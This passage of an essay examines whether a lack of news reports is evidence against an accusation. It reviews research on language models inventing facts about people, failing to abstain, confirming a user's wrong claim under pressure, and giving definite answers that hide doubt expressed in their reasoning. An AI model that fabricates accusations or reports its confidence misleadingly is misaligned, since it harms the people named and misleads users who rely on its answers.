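Hundleby (2020) observes in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* that reasoning from silence lets people dismiss a surprising claim with very little discussion. This saves time when coverage is good but causes mistakes when it is poor. In an article for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who confidently denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, reasoning that he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen, but the decline had received relatively little news coverage.

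According to Goldberg, treating a lack of reports as evidence against a claim assumes that the facts are easy to observe, that reporters are competent and would manage to publish them, and that the reader would come across the result. For claims about people, at least one of these assumptions is often false.

A lack of reports shows little about recent events because reporters need time. If a real bribe has a 10% chance of having been reported after a week, 40% after six months and 80% after three years, then finding no reports lowers a 5% estimate that the bribe happened to 4.6% after a week, 3.1% after six months and 1.1% after three years. A system should therefore give less weight to a lack of reports about last week's rumour than about an old one.

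A lack of reports is weak evidence about local matters because there may be nobody to report them. Goldberg warns in the Illinois Times that many people still assume a level of local coverage that disappeared with the newspapers. The piano teacher's town may have a news website that publishes only press releases and football results, so the lack of a story there about the music school means nothing.

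A search can also miss reports because the tool handles their language badly. If the minister's country has a lively press that would certainly report a bribe, coverage is high, but a system that searches only in English has low recall. The system can fix this by searching in the country's own languages. If it can't, it should tell the user which languages it searched.

In a country where the government controls the newspapers, coverage of its own ministers may be close to zero, and a lack of reports then leaves the voter's estimate at 5%. Foreign newspapers and journalists in exile may be the only sources whose silence is evidence against the claim. Legal threats have a similar but milder effect. An editor may hold back a well-sourced story about someone who can afford to sue, so silence can be weaker evidence about a wealthy person than about an ordinary one.

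Confidential settlements can keep true stories from being reported. An accuser who accepts money and promises not to talk can't help a reporter later, and people may be more willing to pay when the accusation is true. Court filings from before the settlement sometimes remain available, so they are worth searching separately.

Coverage is also poor for conduct that victims seldom report, such as sexual harassment. Goldberg says that mistaken expectations about news coverage contributed to a false impression of how common harassment was on British campuses. Bayruns García imagines a white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s who hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. He rejects the claim because he thinks his newspaper would have reported it. The claim is true, and he hasn't seen it reported because of racial injustice. Prejudice reduces coverage by making reporters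 less likely to believe and publish what Black residents tell them, and a divided society makes the worker less likely to come across any report that does appear.

None of these failures makes a claim more likely to be true. They only remove a reason to doubt it, which returns the user to the prior. "Nobody would have reported this anyway" rebuts the idea that silence proves innocence, but it isn't evidence of guilt. People can also have reasons other than evidence to give someone the benefit of the doubt. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some arguments from ignorance are sound even when the truth would not necessarily have come out. The presumption of innocence seems to be one of these arguments. The parent can therefore keep treating the piano teacher as honest, even though a web search can't show that the teacher is innocent.

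### Silence from people with a motive to speak

A person's silence can be informative, as a newspaper's can. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) considers someone who says nothing when their partner accuses them of an affair. An innocent person would probably deny it, and a guilty one might be reluctant to lie, so in this case silence supports the accusation.

In a test of this idea, 325 British adults read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of a tax reform. The readers took the silence as a sign against whatever the politician would have liked to say. They drew a stronger conclusion when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member with no connection to the finances. Their conclusion was also stronger when the question was asked in a parliament where lying was illegal.

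The same reasoning can help an accused person. Opposition leaders have a strong motive to accuse the minister of taking bribes, but a false accusation would hurt them. If they have studied the road contract and still leave the story to anonymous accounts, that is some evidence against the story. But if a school never discusses former staff, its silence about the piano teacher is as uninformative as a refusal given in every case.

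People can also draw conclusions from what a statement leaves out. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, explain "damning with faint praise" as an inference from the absence of critical information. If the school wrote a long, warm reference for the teacher that never mentioned honesty or teaching, a reader might reasonably wonder why. The reader would have no reason to wonder if the school gives everyone a reference containing only their dates of employment.

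### The reply that silence proves suppression

Someone who believes the minister took bribes may answer, "Of course the newspapers haven't reported it. That shows how powerful these people are." They are treating the lack of reports as evidence *for* the claim.

At a congressional hearing in 1942, Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, was told that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage. He called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and took it to mean that they were waiting for the right moment. The United States went on to intern Japanese Americans. Yudkowsky points out that people planning sabotage might well hold off for a while, but an absence of sabotage is even more likely if no one is planning any.

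In the formula, an empty search raises the probability of a claim only if d is smaller than f. Credible newspapers would have to be more likely to report that the minister took bribes if the minister was innocent than if guilty. If the suppression is perfect, so that d is zero, and f stays at 2%, the voter's estimate rises from 5% to 5.1%. For silence to raise the estimate to 50%, f would have to be about 95%, meaning that credible newspapers would print a false bribery story about nearly every innocent minister who faced such a rumour.

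A press could conceivably behave a little like this, smearing honest officials and protecting corrupt ones who cooperate. But those newspapers wouldn't be credible sources, so their lack of reports wouldn't count in the calculation.

If a lack of reports is evidence for a claim, then a front-page story backed by bank records would have to be evidence against it. Hardly anyone who argues that reports are being suppressed would accept that.

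A commenter on Yudkowsky's post applied a more careful version of this argument to the sabotage case, saying that a lack of reports can be evidence for a disciplined conspiracy over a careless one. Suppose that the 100 unreported bribes in the first table are all perfect cover-ups, and that newspapers expose every other bribe. Before the search, the probability of a bribe with a perfect cover-up is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. After an empty search, it is 100 in 9,410, or 1.06%. The believer is right that a cover-up has become slightly more likely. But the probability that the minister took a bribe at all has fallen from 5% to 1.06%, because the search has ruled out the bribes that newspapers would have exposed.

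The believer can also make the weaker claim that suppression makes the lack of reports worthless as evidence. That is sometimes true, but suppressing a story is hard where there are several independent newspapers. If four newspapers each have an independent one-in-three chance of exposing a real bribe, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 80%. If the construction company silences three of them, that chance falls to 33%, but finding no reports still lowers the voter's estimate from 5% to about 3.4%. Real newspapers are less independent, since they read one another and may all fear the same lawyers. Even so, someone who says that the company has silenced all of them needs separate evidence, such as a leaked instruction to editors or a reporter who resigned when a story was dropped.

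## Whether a model can tell that there is nothing to find

A lack of reports counts as evidence only if the system is right that there are none. The system may miss a report that exists, and a voter may then dismiss a bribery story that a newspaper has documented. Or it may invent a report, such as an audit with a date and a sum of money, and leave the voter believing in a crime for which nobody has evidence. Invented accusations have already led to lawsuits.

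### Why models invent facts about people

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, all without web search, each gave a different wrong title for the same author's doctoral dissertation.

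Developers first train a model to produce text that resembles a huge collection of existing text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Take a mixture of half true and half false statements, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a certain cutoff. Then, roughly,

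share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly

The exact inequality subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. One measures how badly calibrated the model is, and the other is the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Both are small for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday misjudges whether a date is right or wrong about half the time, which is no better than chance. Nearly every birthday it writes for such people will be false.

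A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Most facts about private people appear once or never, so a model is likely to invent things about someone like a piano teacher.

This inequality no longer guarantees any errors on yes-or-no questions, because each has only one wrong answer for each right one, which makes the subtracted term large. "What was the piano teacher dismissed for?" gives a model far more plausible wrong answers to invent than "Was the piano teacher dismissed?"

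A model could avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know", and later training is supposed to teach it when to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage that answer. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for it. On such a test, a model that is 10% sure of an answer scores 0.1 on average by guessing and zero by saying it doesn't know.

They propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. With a threshold of t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

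p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. Suppose a model is 95% sure that the rumour about the minister is false. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and a flat "That's false" would earn 0.5 points on average. At a threshold of 0.99, a mistake costs 99 points, the same answer would lose 4 points on average, and the model should abstain. So even with better tests, somebody has to decide how sure a model must be before it confirms or denies an accusation.

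In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how such guesses begin inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent particular concepts, and some of these lead the model by default to respond that it can't answer. When a name is familiar, other features suppress that default. This works well for a famous athlete, because the model has learned a lot about them. But a name can be familiar enough to switch off the default even when the model has learned almost nothing else about the person, and the model then produces a plausible guess. When the researchers switched on the features for a known name while asking about an unfamiliar person, the model answered that the person played chess.

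If other models work similarly, the people most at risk may be those who are moderately well known, such as a junior minister or a regional newsreader, rather than celebrities or complete unknowns. A reporter who covers fraud trials could be at particular risk, because their name appears next to the word "fraud" in hundreds of articles.

Search tools help models make up fewer answers, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the tools don't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing conclusive, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess.

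### Recognizing that a question has no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 20 models withheld a definite answer when they should have, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The models generally did fairly well when the answer was unknown, but much worse when the question rested on a false assumption or left out necessary information. For example, they abstained almost every time on one set of questions about things nobody knows, and almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details.

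The models handled questions like "Did the minister take bribes?" well. But a model that answers that question properly may still give a bad answer to "Why did the minister take the money?", which assumes something nobody has shown, or to "Was the piano teacher dismissed for theft?", which doesn't say which teacher.

Making models bigger hardly helped. Versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about equally well. Training models to reason step by step before answering reduced abstention by 24% on average in the two models that Kirichenko and colleagues compared with their ordinary versions. These reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt in their working but then gave a definite answer, so a user who read only the final answer would not see the doubt.

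In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with and without a Wikipedia search tool. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models abstained on fewer of the unanswerable ones (47.7%, down from 54.7%).

Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 percentage points on average, and Kimi-K2 improved very slightly. I therefore take the result as evidence that search didn't help these models notice when there was no answer, rather than that it badly harmed them.

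More searching didn't help either. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. The models abstained more when the search results contained evidence that the question had no answer. An audit that cleared the minister might help in the same way, but no such document exists for most rumours.

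### Missing a report that exists

A system can miss a report because the search doesn't return it, the model doesn't open it, or the model reads it but fails to see what it establishes. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separated failures of search from failures of judgement by checking 293 claims twice with the same model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. In the first check, the search covered small collections that held only passages the datasets' annotators had marked as relevant. In the second, it covered all of Wikipedia or thousands of archived web pages.

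In the small collections, a single search gave the model the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. In the full Wikipedia, it did so for 109 of 128 claims (85%), which is one estimate of search recall. Search did much worse on archived web pages. For 39 claims, the collection contained every page that the annotators had cited, but the search returned all of those pages for only six. Other pages may have held the same information, so the count of six probably understates how much the model could have learned. Accuracy did not clearly improve when the model could plan and repeat its searches.

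A model can fail to open a relevant report even when it is the first search result. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) placed a page containing the answer first in the results for two models. The models opened a page that settled the question in only 36% to 46% of attempts, depending on the model and the conversation. A system that behaved like this could say that it had searched for reports about the minister and found none, even though one was at the top of its results.

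Models also misjudge evidence that they have read. In the small collections, Pavlíček and colleagues' system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators considered settled. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained in 15 of those cases, and an automatic check overruled its verdict in the other 18. When ten models read the same passages, their systems answered "not enough information" for 8% to 38% of the settled claims.

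Some of these cases are disagreements about standards of proof. In four of them, the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators labeled the claim refuted, but the model gave a different label, with the explanation that the passages didn't discuss the event itself. For a user asking about a person, knowing where the story came from would be more useful than either label.

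Other cases are plain mistakes. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. According to a sentence the model was given, the holiday does honour them. The model correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim, but then entered the verdict "supported". Eight of the ten models produced contradictions of this kind. An automatic check caught them, but a chatbot without one could tell a user the opposite of what is in its sources.

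### Mistaking related pages for evidence

The same experiment produced a more worrying result for people in public life. Annotators had marked 65 of the Wikipedia claims as having too little evidence to decide. With the small collections, the system correctly said so for 49 of them. With the full Wikipedia, it did so for only 14, and it answered "supported" or "refuted" for 48 of the other 51. The annotators may have missed some evidence, but probably not often enough to explain such a large drop.

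For 39 of these claims, the small collection had contained nothing about the subject. The full Wikipedia had pages about the subject, and the model treated them as if they settled the claim. It was good at noticing when there were no pages about a subject, but bad at noticing when the available pages didn't contain the relevant information. Anthropic found much the same with names, where familiarity with a person took the place of knowledge about them.

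A search on the piano teacher would find almost nothing, and a model would probably say so. A search on the minister would find speeches, interviews, an asset declaration and several articles about the road contract. None of them supports the bribery claim, but the model could misread any of them as evidence for it.

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven teams' systems handled 1,000 real claims that fact-checkers had examined. The systems averaged 0.03 out of 1 on claims with too little evidence and 0.02 on claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, compared with 0.28 on refuted claims. No system scored above 0.1 on either of the first two types.

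These scores make the systems look worse than they were. A system earned credit only if it also retrieved evidence close enough to the annotators' own, and the rules limited teams to models that could run on one graphics card in about a minute per claim. Some teams' systems never gave the verdict that a claim had too little evidence, but this lowered their scores only slightly because such claims made up only 4.2% of the test.

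A smaller check in the same study avoids most of these problems. People read the systems' retrieved evidence and judged what it showed. When they thought it was insufficient, the systems had still called the claim supported or refuted about 70% of the time. The sample was only 198 ratings, but the check directly tests whether a system can detect that its own evidence is too weak.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 claims, once with the annotators' evidence mixed with passages about other claims, and once with only the passages about other claims.

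| Model | Definite verdicts with the evidence | Definite verdicts without it | Correct overall with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 203 of 300 | 43 of 300 | 186 of 300 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters | 146 of 300 | 21 of 300 | 156 of 300 |

Both models clearly detected when the evidence was gone. The larger one gave fewer unsupported verdicts, but it also abstained more often when the evidence was there. Most of the verdicts given without evidence matched the annotators', so they weren't random guesses. The models may have memorized the claim, or a passage may have happened to bear on it. But a user who asked for the source would not have received a good one.

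One claim in this test was that two named men had gone to jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, and the larger one refused to because nothing linked those names to the crime. The larger model's answer counted as an error because the claim was true. For questions about people, though, its caution seems right, because a system that attaches a conviction to a name when the other details fit will eventually attach one to the wrong person.

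Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a system in which some copies of a model propose evidence, another copy audits it, and a program checks that each quotation is genuine. When the system was given the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and no relevant evidence, it found a passage about a prank website called React 365 and declared the claim refuted. The quotation was genuine, but it concerned an unrelated news story. A check that catches invented reports about the minister can therefore still miss a real report about somebody else with the same surname.

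Individually true posts can have a similar effect. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), 12 of 14 models accepted more than 65% of rumours that the posts they read did not establish.

### What was said earlier in the conversation

Whether a model abstains also depends on the conversation so far. Pagadala and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory and put the wrong answer back into the conversation. They presented it either as the model's own confident earlier reply or as the claim of a user who was certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. They also gave the model passages that were on topic but didn't contain the right answer, so abstaining was usually the best response.

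A confident earlier reply in the conversation made some models abstain less often. The abstention rate fell by 31.9 percentage points for Google's Gemma 4 and by 6.7 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Gemma abstained in 383 cases when nothing preceded the question, but it repeated its own wrong answer in 160 of those cases when that answer was already in the conversation.

An insistent user made two of the four models abstain more often, by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. Gemma barely changed, and Nvidia's Nemotron almost never abstained under any condition. The pressure and the request for confirmation changed together, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. A model asked to "please confirm" something may simply reply that it can't.

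A user's insistence on a wrong claim did more damage when the passages contained the right answer. In that case, Nemotron repeated the claim in 49.1% of its responses. Accuracy for gpt-oss fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, and the model abstained more often than it agreed with the user.

A user who writes "I'm certain the minister took the money, please confirm it" could therefore get a more cautious answer from one model and a false confirmation from another. The effect of earlier replies is easier to guard against. If a system has wrongly said that prosecutors investigated the minister, it should search again before repeating the claim. A user who doubts an answer can also ask the question in a new conversation.

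### Do newer models do better?

The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, and so are several of those that Xie and colleagues tested. The November 2026 studies of abstention used newer models, but only open-weight ones, none much larger than 120 billion parameters. None of these tests includes the strongest commercial models of late 2026, whose error rates may be quite different.

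Newer models don't all behave alike, however. In Pagadala and colleagues' tests, when the passages lacked the answer, Gemma abstained 57.8% of the time and Nemotron 0.6%, although both are recent and of similar size, so a good result for one model is little evidence about another.

The test questions also cover trivia, mathematics, medicine and public affairs, and the results don't separate accusations against individuals from everything else. A developer could test a system on such accusations directly by collecting its answers about ministers, minor public figures and private people, and having researchers check each answer thoroughly. The researchers could then calculate what share of the "no reports" answers were wrong because a report existed, and what share of the cited reports didn't exist or were about someone else.

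### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize give the last three a zero. Training models to do well on those benchmarks therefore works against this ranking.

The ranking is also hard to apply to an accusation. A flat "no" about the minister would probably be a confident right answer, but it could be a confident wrong one. The model can't tell from a ranking alone whether that risk is acceptable.

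In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) assume that wrongly supporting a scientific claim does more harm than wrongly rejecting it, and that abstaining does no harm. They found that withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduced errors among the remaining answers. The first assumption suits accusations fairly well, since wrongly supporting one harms an innocent person. But abstaining does some harm too, both to voters and to anyone falsely accused.

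"I found no credible report" avoids the gamble, provided that the system searched competently and read what it found.

OpenAI's preference for ordinary words over percentages makes sense here. Kalai and colleagues note that exact figures can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain" of a birthday. In the minister's case, "I could only read the first paragraph of two newspaper articles" is also more useful than "I'm 80% sure", because the voter then knows what to check.

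Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when official bodies disagree, and admit when it doesn't know something. A model that followed this would not treat a ministry's denial as proof. But a rule about expressing confidence honestly can't correct mistaken confidence. If a familiar name makes a model too sure of a guess, the model can report its confidence honestly and still mislead the user.

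### What a model should disclose about its search

An answer should name the sources searched and the date, or say that the model didn't search, but these details don't reveal most of the failures above. The system should also disclose:

- which pages it opened, as opposed to those it only saw in a list of results;
- what it tried and failed to read, such as articles behind a paywall, and whether it stopped because it reached a limit on searches;
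- whether any report it cites names the person, and how it ruled out others with the same name;
- any earlier statement in the conversation that it now withdraws.

Most of this can go behind a link, as long as the answer itself includes anything that could change the conclusion. For the minister, the system might write, "I opened nine of the 30 results, and none supports the claim. I couldn't read two regional newspaper articles about the road contract, so those are worth checking before you rely on this."

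The list of searches and opened pages should come from the software's log rather than the model's description, because a model can invent a search just as it can invent an audit.

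## What readers conclude from each wording

Even if a system searches well and describes its search accurately, the voter may form a wrong idea of the minister, because readers draw conclusions that the words don't state. Psychologists have tested many of the wordings in the four answers. Most of their experiments used headlines or short statements about people the participants didn't know, and a few used answers from AI.

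### Headlines that ask and headlines that deny

In 1981, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues compared headlines that asserted something damaging about a person, asked whether it was true, or denied it. Readers thought almost as badly of the person after reading the question as after reading the assertion. The denial did less harm, but readers still thought worse of that person than of someone in a neutral headline.

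One explanation is that people usually have a reason for asking a question. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) argue in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that observers who hear a leading question infer that the questioner had evidence for what it assumes. The answer can also mislead observers, because the person answering tries to cooperate.

A voter who asks a chatbot whether the minister took bribes knows that only a rumour prompted the question. Someone who sees a screenshot of the question doesn't know that, and may assume the voter had better grounds for asking. A chatbot can cause the same problem when it suggests follow-up questions. If the voter asks what the minister has done for rural roads and the chatbot suggests "Has the minister ever faced bribery allegations?", the chatbot introduces the innuendo itself.

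Research also suggests that misinformation is harder to correct when it is implied than when it is stated, though the reason is uncertain (Reynolds, 2020, *Why Does Misinformation Persist?*). For example, a summary might mention that the minister dined with the construction company's director a week before the ministry awarded the contract. If both facts are true, there is no false sentence to retract, even if the innuendo is false.

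### When readers forget the "not"

A reader may remember "Tom is not guilty" as "Tom is innocent", or as "guilty" with a "not" attached. In the second case, the reader may later forget the "not". *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"* (Mayo, Schul and Burnstein, 2004) tested which of these happens.

In their second experiment, 224 students read one-line descriptions in Hebrew, such as "Tom is not a tidy person", and judged whether various behaviours fitted them. Some traits had an obvious opposite, like tidy and messy, while others, like "responsible" and "romantic", had no ready opposite. After five minutes on another task, the students wrote down the descriptions from memory. They left out the "not" in 38% of the negated descriptions when the trait had no ready opposite, turning "not responsible" into "responsible", for example, compared with 14% when it had one.

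Half of the students saw wrong descriptions marked with a red background instead of the word "not." The gap was wider among the students who saw the word "not", at 45% versus 10%.

Mayo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that is closer to a conversation with a chatbot. People watched a video of an apartment and then answered questions about objects in it, some of which weren't there. They correctly said they hadn't seen the absent ones. Twenty minutes later, they were more likely to wrongly recognize those objects than absent objects nobody had asked about.

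A reader who sees "I found no credible report that the minister took bribes" could forget the "no" and vaguely remember a credible report about bribes. The system can't vouch for the minister, but it can describe the evidence in a sentence with no negation to forget, such as "The story comes from anonymous accounts."

The students worked quickly through dozens of descriptions of strangers and had no reason to remember any of them. A voter who cares about one minister would probably remember more, so the 38% is not an estimate of how many users will forget a chatbot's denial.

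### Allegations from sources that readers distrust

An attributed summary relies on readers giving less weight to a claim from a poor source. *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility* (Baum and Abdel Rahman, 2020) found that readers may not do this when they judge the person the claim is about.

Thirty participants, mostly young women, looked at web pages in the style of well-known German news outlets. Each page showed an unfamiliar face and a headline about something good, bad or neutral the person had done. Half the faces appeared on pages imitating outlets Germans tend to trust, and half on pages imitating outlets they tend to distrust. After a break, the participants saw the faces alone and judged each person.

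Participants rated people with a negative headline about 1.5 points less likable on a five-point scale than people with a neutral one. The outlet that carried the headline made no detectable difference, even though participants rated the trusted outlets about three points higher for trustworthiness on another five-point scale. A separate group, whose eye movements the researchers tracked, spent almost a second looking at the logo on each page.

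Qualifying words did not help either. A related study used sentences such as "He allegedly bullied his trainee". Participants understood that "allegedly" marked the claim as uncertain, but judged the person as though the word weren't there.

Thirty people are too few to rule out a modest effect of the source. The researchers showed each page five times and asked participants to base their judgements on what they had read, which may have drawn attention to the headlines. Participants may also have remembered the headlines but forgotten their sources.

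Other experiments found that sources matter a great deal when people judge whether a claim is true. *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* reports that people found factual headlines more reliable when they came from an outlet described as highly credible. The difference was 1.29 standard deviations (d = 1.29), and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. In the four experiments of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, both a credible source and repetition made statements seem truer.

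These results are compatible because the participants answered different questions. Judging whether a claim is true gives people a reason to think about its source, while judging the person it describes may not. A voter who reads that an anonymous account accused the minister could therefore doubt the claim and still like the minister less. A system can probably reduce this risk by explaining why the source is weak, for instance that the account has shown no sign of access to the company's records, instead of leaving the reader to infer it from the word "anonymous".

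### What is left after a refutation

Even a clear refutation may not restore someone's reputation. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) found in three experiments that negative political information kept shaping attitudes after a correction had discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson calls the remaining effect a belief echo.

In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) measured how much a refuted accusation still affects people's impressions of a candidate. Americans read short biographies of fictional candidates and then two mock social media posts about each. For a third of the candidates, the first post accused them of misconduct and the second refuted the accusation. Another third faced an accusation with no refutation, and the rest faced no accusation. Participants then rated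 how warmly they felt towards each candidate.

| Comparison | First experiment (437 people) | Second experiment (517 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from the initial rating after an accusation with no refutation | d = 1.29 | d = 1.34 |
| Drop from the initial rating after an accusation and a refutation | d = 0.39 | d = 0.36 |
| Gap between refuted and never accused, at once | d = 0.56 | d = 0.50 |
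| The same gap after 20 to 30 minutes | d = 0.27 | d = 0.27 |
| The same gap after two days (402 people) | not measured | d = 0.27 |

The refutation removed most of the damage, and about half of what remained disappeared within half an hour. The rest was still there two days later. Participants were also less likely to vote for a cleared candidate than for one whom nobody had accused.

Forgetting doesn't explain the gap in ratings, which remained when Cohen and colleagues counted only the cases in which participants correctly remembered which posts they had seen. The gap was larger among younger people and those who said they relied on their intuition, but political orientation made no difference.

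An accusation does not always harm someone's reputation after it is retracted. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, gave participants 27 statements about a man called John. Most were dull, but one was a damaging claim, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. Some participants later read a retraction. In one of three experiments, people who had read the retraction still thought worse of John than people who had never read the accusation. In the other two, the retraction completely undid the damage to their opinion of him.

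Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that an accusation may have a lasting effect when it fits what people already believe. They note that Thorson found the echo only when the accused candidate belonged to the party the participant opposed. In another of their studies, a wrong diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression still affected judgements of a patient after it was retracted, perhaps because it matched existing prejudices about mental illness. This finding adds to the case for refusing questions about a person's health, since even a corrected rumour could do lasting harm.

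If this explanation is right, the minister is at greater risk than the piano teacher, because many voters already expect politicians to take bribes, while hardly anyone expects piano teachers to steal. But the evidence for it is mixed. When the researchers added details that supported the claim about John's affair, such as a visit to a marriage therapist, the echo still didn't appear reliably.

### Why corrections can work and still leave a mark

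Many researchers are more optimistic about corrections. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022) ran eight experiments during the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign, questioning the same people more than once. Fact-checks reliably made beliefs more accurate, and the improvement lasted, though it faded over time. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) cites other studies in which people's beliefs moved toward the evidence, even about conspiracy theories.

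Ecker, Swire-Thompson and other psychologists found that repeating a false claim to correct it seldom makes people believe it more, a backfire effect that journalists used to worry about. Swire-Thompson (2022) describes an experiment in which people believed misinformation less when they remembered the correction, and reminders that accompanied corrections made beliefs more accurate. If an answer never mentions the rumour, the reader can't connect the correction to it.

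Coppock and colleagues, who include Thorson, also found that the effects on attitudes were minuscule. This helps to explain how fact-checks can correct beliefs while reputations stay damaged. An audit may change a voter's belief about whether a minister took money but barely affect the voter's trust in the minister. Trust is not a factual question that an audit can settle, and people seldom keep track of why they feel as they do.

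Thorson's results suggest that an echo can arise automatically or through deliberate thought. In the automatic case, the bad feeling outlasts the belief that caused it. In the deliberate case, a voter might accept that this story was false but reason that people wouldn't make up stories about a minister with a clean record. That reasoning is weak if the accounts accuse almost everybody, and a system could mention this.

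How much people already know about the person probably matters too. Voters in the middle of a presidential campaign had firm opinions of the candidates, so one more claim or correction changed little. Cohen and colleagues' participants had read only a short biography, so an accusation was a large part of what they knew. Much the same is true of a parent who has just moved to town and hears one story about the piano teacher.

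In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants that the claims were false, so participants should have kept almost no suspicion. For an unsupported claim, the voter should keep some, such as the 1.1% in the earlier calculation. "I found no credible report" is also weaker than a refutation, so in Cohen and colleagues' terms, the harm to the minister would probably fall between the effects of a refuted and an unrefuted accusation, which is a wide range.

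### "Unlikely" and other vague words

An AI system can express doubt in words or numbers. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in many countries to assign probabilities to phrases used by the UN's climate panel, such as "very unlikely", which the panel defines as a probability below 10%. People's answers for the same phrase varied widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the intended range next to the phrase brought their answers closer to it.

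When readers take a low probability to be closer to 50% than it is, the accused person seems more likely to be guilty. If the system calls a 1% chance "very unlikely" and the voter takes that to mean 25%, the voter may end up more suspicious than before. OpenAI's preference for ordinary words over percentages therefore has a drawback, although a percentage for the claim about the minister would give a false impression of precision.

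Small changes in an AI's wording also have a large effect on how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Between those extremes, phrases that look like synonyms had very different rates.

| Opening of the AI's answer | How often people relied on it |
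|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The figures are all multiples of 4%, so each phrase probably received only about 25 judgements, and the order of the middle three could easily be due to chance.

### Hedges that come from an AI

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested hedges in a setting more like real use. In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most also saw answers based on replies from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a personal hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

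| | No hedges | Personal hedge | Impersonal hedge | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

Personal hedges made people agree with the AI less and get more questions right. People who saw impersonal hedges shifted in the same direction, but they didn't differ significantly from people who saw no hedges. Personal hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them.

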